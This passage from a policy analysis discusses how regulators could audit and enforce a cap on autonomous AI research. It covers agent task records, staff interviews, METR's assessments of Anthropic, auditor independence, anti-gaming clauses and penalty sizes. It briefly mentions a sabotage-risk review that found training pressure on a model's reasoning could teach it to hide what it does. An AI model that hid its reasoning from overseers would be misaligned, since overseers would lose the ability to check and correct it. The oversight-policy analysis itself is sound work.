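The auditor could not find the 60 tasks that the firm moved out by checking its computing or hours, because another company pays for them. But the results still have to come back to the firm. If every accepted result changes the firm's shared code or its training recipe, there would be 1,000 changes in the month, 60 of them without a task record. A random sample of 50 changes would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 60. But some changes come from free software that outsiders wrote, so the auditor would have to ask about each one. Code histories also do not reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote a line. Chan and colleagues note that developers may have to build systems to track this, and mention a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, an AI coding tool company.

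The firm keeps all these records itself and could alter them, so an auditor should prefer any that can be checked against outside records, such as a cloud provider's invoices or payroll filings with the tax authority. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A rise could indicate automation, and the figure would come from financial accounts, which are harder to change for the sake of one rule. But the percentage would also rise if the firm bought more chips for a larger training run.

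### OpenAI's records of its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the kind of figures an auditor would want. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

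The success rate measures how often agents completed certain tasks without help, not the share of all research that was autonomous. If a researcher studied the finished result and was free to reject it, the task is assisted under the cap's definition, even if the agent needed no help. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its agents complete 46% of such tasks without help and that 25% of its research is autonomous. An auditor who saw both figures should ask who reviewed the results.

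Success rates can also rise when agents have not improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a team delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the proportion of monitoring from 20% to 60%, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with the same agents.

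TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A developer that counts a task as soon as the agent stops will record more autonomous work than one that waits until people have checked for mistakes.

Spending is easier to record than success, but a ratio of dollars to tasks would soon become inaccurate. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median researcher who used coding agents spent a little over $600 a day in mid-August. TechRadar gives $1,500 for September, and the October figure was about four times the August one. An auditor who applied August's computing cost per autonomous task to the October bill would have inferred four times as many autonomous tasks. Researchers may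 instead have given agents longer tasks, run several attempts at once or used a more expensive model. The auditor would have to update the ratio every month, using a sample of tasks with known costs.

Small differences in units can also mislead. OpenAI counts agents' time in agent-workdays. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's September publication gave a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Infobae gives the November figure as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, so the increase is nearly 160%, rather than the 84% found by comparing 3.1 and 5.7 directly. A regulator should specify the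 units before the first report.

Under a cap, an auditor could still use these records by starting with the people who ran the most agents and asking how they found time to make a real decision on each task. iXBT reports that more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% ran at least 16. If each agent finishes a task in two hours, four agents would produce 16 results in an eight-hour day, which leaves the researcher half an hour for each result, and 16 agents would leave seven and a half minutes.

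### Asking the staff

Interviews can reveal who made a decision when the records cannot. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the initial stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher reported coming up with the main idea alone, but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Logs of computing use or hours worked would not show this, but even an honest answer does not settle whether the researcher or the agent contributed more.

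Surveys reach more people than interviews but produce weaker evidence. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Under a cap, questions about specific events would probably work better, because an engineer may clearly remember whether she read a recent result before signing off on it even if she cannot say what fraction of her team's work is autonomous.

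Who chooses the interviewees also matters. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 researchers know that it has been relabelling tasks. An auditor who interviews 15 at random has an 82% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 10% for a single interview. If the firm chooses whom to send, the chance may be close to zero. Someone who knows may still say nothing, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that the auditor learns of the relabelling.

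### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest existing outside check on such records is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause, so it did not estimate an autonomous share. But it had access to most of the records a reconciliation would need. According to thezvi, these included spending on agents over time, lines of code, pull requests, headcount, training compute, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. In a small number of cases Anthropic withheld information because it was too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

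METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, or standard tests, grew before and after October 2025. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that the scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

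METR's wider range allows for problems that a statistical interval leaves out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists some of them. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated how much the pace would increase with further automation.

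METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number is very uncertain. It would be a mistake to treat the 80% as the share of research that AI does when applying a cap, because a tool can account for most of a gain in speed while people make every decision.

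The assessment also shows how much a result can depend on what the developer includes. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it also covers models that Anthropic has not released. METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone with access to both the public and the internal evidence could have noticed this, though it is not evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

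Readers of METR's report can check little of it. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. According to Infobae, METR thinks the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

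That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for metrics such as the division of computing power. A second evaluator could then check whether it reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, even if neither evaluator could publish that evidence.

### Why faster progress does not reveal the autonomous share

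A developer's pace of progress isn't enough to determine its autonomous share, because very different shares can produce the same pace. Suppose one developer's researchers use AI to finish twice as many tasks as before and make a real decision in each, so its autonomous share is 0%. At a second developer, researchers work as they always did while agents complete an equal number of tasks alone, which makes its share 50%. If the tasks are equally valuable, both developers progress twice as fast as before.

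Anthropic appears closer to the first of these cases, because METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assistance. That description would also best suit a developer that wanted to appear in control.

A developer's pace of progress could still be evidence against a specific claim. If the example firm said it had met the cap by dropping 200 of its 1,000 monthly tasks, its progress should slow by about a fifth, assuming all tasks contribute equally. This slowdown would be hard to measure, because a developer that went from 2 times the historical pace to 1.6 times would still be well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and its pace without the cap would be hard to know. A firm that said it had given people a real part in 150 more tasks might not slow down at all if it had hired enough reviewers.

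There is also disagreement about how well benchmark scores reflect research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work at OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predict. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark as a success or a failure. If he is right, a developer's scores could rise quickly while its agents still did little research on their own. An auditor should therefore use the pace of progress to decide which firms to examine first, and use the task records to measure the share.

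### How much depends on a cooperative developer

An earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shows how much an outside evaluator may have to take on trust. It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging work at the company or elsewhere. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked it to let employees see the answers. METR also obtained permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation.

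Anthropic found participants through an open call for volunteers on Slack, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into one model compared with another.

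One of METR's follow-up questions did expose an error. Anthropic had initially said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The process worked because Anthropic was willing to look for evidence against its own answer. A developer trying to game the review could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little evidence to contradict it.

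Embedded evaluators could reduce this dependence. They are outsiders who work inside a company and can follow its research as it happens. Anthropic has committed to hosting some. McCandlish describes them as separate from METR's assessment and says that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. Under a cap, they could attend meetings and whiteboard discussions that leave no record. They might also notice when a team presented results that nobody there seemed to have worked on. But they could not observe work done at a contractor's office, and they might come to share the outlook of the people around them. If the developer chose them and could end the arrangement, they would also have a reason not to cause trouble.

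### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on that last problem comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe what happened when they changed this arrangement. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years.

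For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

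The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might get much less than the full effect. For a cap, the full package would require the regulator to assign auditors from an approved list, all developers to pay into a common fund, and a second team to repeat part of each audit. If an auditor rated 200 of the example firm's tasks, a second team could re-rate 20 of them in about ten hours, at half an hour each.

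The arrangement would be harder to run in AI research. Few organisations can judge frontier research, so a developer could get to know all of them, and random assignment among three or four would offer limited protection. Some of these organisations' staff might hope to work for a developer later. A developer could also withhold access to its models from an evaluator it disliked.

Repeating an audit would also be less conclusive than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney and compare readings. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a researcher made a real decision. If auditors' pay depended on matching the second team, they might start to guess how that team would rate a task instead of judging it themselves. The regulator could limit this by basing the accuracy bonus only on tasks with a clear answer, such as those where the logs show that nobody opened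 the result before it went into the next model.

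## Writing and enforcing a cap that is harder to game

### A fixed definition or a clause about purpose

An auditor who finds that a developer has split its assisted tasks in two can do little about it unless the cap prohibits splitting. Drafters can try to list every method of gaming the cap in advance, or they can add a general clause against arrangements that defeat the cap's purpose. A list lets firms check whether a plan is allowed before they start, and it limits how far a regulator can stretch the rule. But firms can also use the list to find methods it doesn't prohibit.

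Tax authorities have the same problem, and many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, applies to an arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude that gaining a tax advantage was one of its main purposes, and if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority may then cancel the advantage, but it must first get the opinion of an independent panel, and if the case goes to court it must prove that the arrangement was abusive.

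A similar clause could let a regulator recalculate a developer's share after the developer changed how it divides, labels, assigns or schedules its research. It would apply if lowering the reported share was a main purpose of the change and people's part in the work had not grown to match. If the example firm split its assisted tasks, the regulator would put its share back to 40%. A firm that moved its reviewers from a few long projects to many short experiments would probably keep its lower figure, since a reasonable manager might do that anyway. The regulator could infer the purpose from the circumstances, without an incriminating message. A mistake would do less harm than a wrongful prosecution for structuring, because the regulator would only be correcting a number.

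The drawback is uncertainty, since an honest firm that reorganises its teams might wait months to learn whether the regulator objects. The regulator could offer rulings in advance, but it would need expert staff to give them quickly, and research methods change from month to month. The British test also catches only blatant cases, so a firm that gamed its share down from 27% to 25% would probably escape. A precise definition for ordinary cases, with the clause as a backstop, seems better than either alone.

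### Several measures at once

A cap could also require firms to pass more than one test. Suppose it limits autonomous work to 25% of tasks and 25% of hours, counting each task as the hours it would take without AI, and requires staff to spend an average of at least four hours on each assisted task. The example firm's staff spend 2,400 hours a month on its 600 assisted tasks, so their average starts at exactly four hours. The table shows the firm's results if each task would take eight hours without AI.

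| What the firm does | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Staff hours per assisted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives people a real part in 150 autonomous tasks | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| Splits every assisted task in two | 25% | 40% (fails) | 2 (fails) |
| Merges all autonomous tasks in pairs | 25% | 40% (fails) | 4 |
| Relabels 150 autonomous tasks | 25% | 25% | 3.2 (fails) |
| Moves 200 autonomous tasks to another company | 25% | 25% | 4 |

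To relabel 150 tasks and still pass, the firm would have to add 600 staff hours a month, as many as honest reviews would take. Once it has paid for those hours, it gains little by not using them for reviews. However, it could save money by having junior staff sit in front of open files, so the rule would need to specify whose hours count. Transfers pass all three tests, so the cap would also need a rule about outside work.

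The minimum would hurt a firm whose tools let people review a task properly in three hours. More tests also produce more false alarms. If an honest firm faces five tests that each wrongly flag it in 5% of months, and the errors are independent, at least one test will flag it in about 23% of months (1 − 0.95^5), and two or more will in only about 2%. A regulator could therefore ask questions after one failed test in a month and start a full audit after two.

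### How much to reveal about audits

Publishing the audit methods lets honest firms prepare, allows outsiders to criticise weak tests, and makes it harder for a regulator to treat firms differently. But a dishonest firm can also use the published methods to learn what it needs to fix. Suppose an auditor has six tests and the firm has found ways around four of them. If the auditor announces that it will use two of those four, the firm passes. If the auditor secretly picks two of the six at random, the chance that the firm can evade both is (4/6) × (3/5), or 40%.

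The US tax authority publishes its rules but keeps secret the formula that helps it select returns for audit. A regulator could similarly publish the definition of an autonomous task, with worked examples, but keep secret which tasks and tests it will choose. If it accused a firm, it would have to disclose its evidence, including any secret test, so that the firm could answer the charge.

An auditor's tests would also become less secret over time. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires each audit report to describe the method and the information the auditor reviewed. Because the developer receives the report, an auditor working under such a law would need to change some tests every year.

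### Fixed or revised task definitions

Fixed definitions let a regulator compare one year with the next, but they become outdated. Suppose that two years after a cap takes effect, the example firm reports 250 autonomous tasks out of 1,000. Its agents also do 300 tasks that nobody counts, because tasks of that kind did not exist when the drafters wrote the list. The true share is 550/1,300, or 42%, rather than the reported 25%.

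California's SB 53 already includes a procedure for regular revision. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". It must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies a definition covers, and the same criterion would suit a cap. The department only makes recommendations to the legislature, so an obvious loophole could stay open for a long time.

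Letting the regulator change the definitions would be faster, but developers would lobby at every revision, and they know far more about the work than the regulator does. Revisions also make it hard to tell whether a change in the share came from the work or the definition. To separate the two, firms could report under both the old and new definitions for three months. If the old definition gives 25% and the new one gives 29% for the same work, the difference comes from the definition.

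### One limit or a sliding charge

Under a single limit, a small change in the recorded figure can be worth a lot of money. Until December 2014, a buyer in Britain who paid £250,001 for a home owed about £5,000 more in tax than one who paid £250,000. Sales clustered just below that price. The government then changed the tax so that each rate applied only to the part of the price within its band.

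Suppose a developer pays a fixed $20 million a year if its share exceeds 25%. A developer at 27% can save $20 million by hiding two percentage points. If the charge is instead $1 million for each point above 20%, the same developer owes $7 million and saves only $2 million by hiding those two points. An honest one-point measurement error would also cost $1 million, whereas under the fixed charge it could cost $20 million. A developer at 40% can still save $15 million by hiding 15 points, but an auditor can more easily find a distortion that large.

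The objection to a sliding charge is that it lets firms pay to exceed the limit. If the 15 points are worth $40 million a year to the firm, or about $2.7 million each, it will pay $1 million a point. The government also has no reliable way to find out what a point is worth. A compromise would require only reporting for shares up to 15%, charge for each point from there to 35%, and prohibit anything higher. The prohibition creates another threshold, so auditors would still have to look closely at firms that report 34%.

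### How large the penalty must be

A firm that cares only about money will evade the cap if it expects to gain by doing so. Let G be the value of evasion, p the chance that the regulator detects and proves it, and F the total the firm then loses. Evasion stops paying when

pF > G, or F > G / p

If evading the cap is worth $40 million a year to a developer and the chance of being fined is 20%, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. If the regulator detects 20% of cases but can prove only half of those, the fine must exceed $400 million.

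The $40 million is an assumption, and most of it would have to come from the value of speed. Honest reviews would take the example firm 7,200 staff hours a year, or $3.6 million at $500 an hour. If evasion saved only that amount, a penalty above $18 million would be enough to deter it. Evasion becomes much more valuable if the firm cannot find reviewers and would otherwise have to drop a fifth of its output, so a government that helped train reviewers would need a smaller penalty.

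No current law caps autonomous research, so none sets a penalty for exceeding a cap. But the maximum fines in other laws show how far penalties of that size would go. The EU AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. In Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The table shows the maximum fines for a hypothetical firm with a turnover of $10 billion that files 12 false monthly reports, assuming each report counts as a separate violation under the two state laws.

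| Penalty rule | Most the firm could lose | Chance of being caught needed to deter evasion worth $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | 13% |
| Illinois, $1 million and then $3 million each | $34 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, $1 million each | $12 million | No chance is high enough |
| British GAAR, repayment plus a 60% penalty | $64 million | 62.5% |

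Under either state law, the firm would gain more than it paid in penalties even if it were certain to be caught. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. At that level, penalties for the 12 reports could have totaled $120 million, enough to deter the firm if its chance of being caught exceeded 33%.

How a law counts violations can matter more than the fine for each one. If each of the 150 tasks relabelled every month were a separate violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1.8 billion a year. That would be far too harsh for labels that honest experts disagree on, so a drafter might count each task separately only if the firm knew its label was false.

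These figures are maximums, and actual fines are often much lower. If the European fine came to $100 million, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 13% to 40%. Better detection is usually a cheaper deterrent than a higher fine. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty from $200 million to $80 million, and having experts rate 200 tasks takes only about 100 hours. The calculation also leaves out motives other than money. English ambulance managers seem to have responded mainly to the threat to their reputations, and an executive who must personally sign each report may be more careful than one would expect from the company's financial incentives alone.

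### What current instruments could carry

Illinois has the most useful audit requirement. Starting in January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets it as part of a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. The engrossed bill gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

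However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. According to Skadden, the state agency in Illinois may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. If legislators extended those fees to audits, the agency could assign and pay the auditors itself.

Illinois's auditors will check safety rules, not the share of research done autonomously, but a developer could voluntarily bring a cap within the scope of their audits. Both SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill require large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Writing a 25% limit into that framework would arguably make the limit enforceable, and SB 53 explicitly penalises a failure to comply. But the developer could later remove the limit, as long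 as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

Two California laws from September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved ones. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one sponsor said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework". But neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

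From 2029, only registered auditors in California may examine the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. These would probably include controls for complying with a cap, if the state adopted one. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could re-examine the share of research that AI did autonomously in an earlier year. The final law's rules on conflicts of interest are weaker than those in an earlier draft. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the draft barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. The governor has also asked for advice, by 16 November 2026, on placing approved auditors inside frontier companies.

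Employees who know that a reported share is false have uneven protection. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that her team was relabelling tasks would normally fall outside them. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if the cap were legally binding, because that law protects employees who report violations of the law. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protections during drafting. A drafter could close these gaps by protecting anyone who works on the research or its records, whoever employs them.

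The least demanding instrument is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. Each company is supposed to have an internal team that checks its controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. President Trump said the accord's purpose was for companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

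That committee could receive a monthly share and ask why it had fallen. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could report shares that nobody could compare. The accord is also voluntary, so a company would face no penalty under it for reporting a false share.

### Is a gameable cap worth having?

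Suppose the example firm responds to a cap by giving people a real part in 60 of its 400 autonomous tasks and relabelling another 90. Its true share falls from 40% to 34%, but it reports 25%.

Someone who thinks a gameable cap is worse than none would point to the 25% figure, which reassures people without protecting them, like the human oversight policies that Ben Green criticises. Staff who relabel tasks also corrupt the records researchers would need to track the trend, and honest developers pay for reviews that a dishonest rival avoids.

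A supporter of the cap would point to the 34%. People now take part in 60 more tasks a month, and the firm has to work to hide the rest. It has also signed 12 statements a year that an auditor or a former employee can later prove false. Without a cap, approving work unread breaks no rule, so a regulator that found out could do nothing. The English health targets partly support this view, since waiting times fell even though some hospitals cheated.

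The disagreement depends largely on what the government would know without a cap. If developers would otherwise accurately report 40%, the false 25% does real damage. If they would publish nothing, or whatever figure suited them, the government loses little information because of the cap. A cap with SB 53's fines and no audits would be hard to defend in either case, because the firm could profit even if caught and the public would still see a reassuring number. Frequent audits strengthen the case for a cap, since they can lead to a corrected number as well as a penalty.

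A government could reduce the cap's effect on the accuracy of its data by collecting one set of figures for statistics and another for enforcement. US law allows the government to use individual census answers only for statistics, which gives people less reason to lie. A statistical office could collect research figures from developers under the same rule, while the regulator enforced the cap with its own audits. But the office might then learn that a firm had exceeded the cap and be unable to tell the regulator, and developers might not trust the office to keep their figures confidential.

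IFP takes a middle position in its August 2026 report, proposing to measure and publish first. IFP wants companies to publish how often people review or intervene in each type of task they delegate to AI, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and by humans, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It opposes requiring these figures by law and would reserve mandatory disclosure for risk management. For example, it supports the reporting provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

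IFP does not rule out limits. It recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation draw up guidelines that include risk thresholds and required levels of human oversight during automated research. But it does not argue that the current level of automation justifies putting these into effect. Measuring first would help a drafter choose between caps of 25% and 50%, because the choice would otherwise be little more than a guess.

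But companies game published figures too. A developer may want to report a high share when it is raising money and a low one when legislators are worried, and if publication is voluntary, it can change the definition or stop publishing. Expecting a later cap also gives it a reason to overstate the share. If legislators plan to set each firm's limit five percentage points below its published average, the example firm can publish 45% instead of its true 40%. Its limit will then be 40%, and it won't have to change anything.

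Still, firms probably face less pressure to distort a published figure than one subject to a legal limit, because no fine depends on whether the published figure is 24% or 26%. A government could require confidential reports and audit them for a year before announcing how it would set any cap. Firms would then not know whether a high or low figure would help them, though they would probably try to guess.
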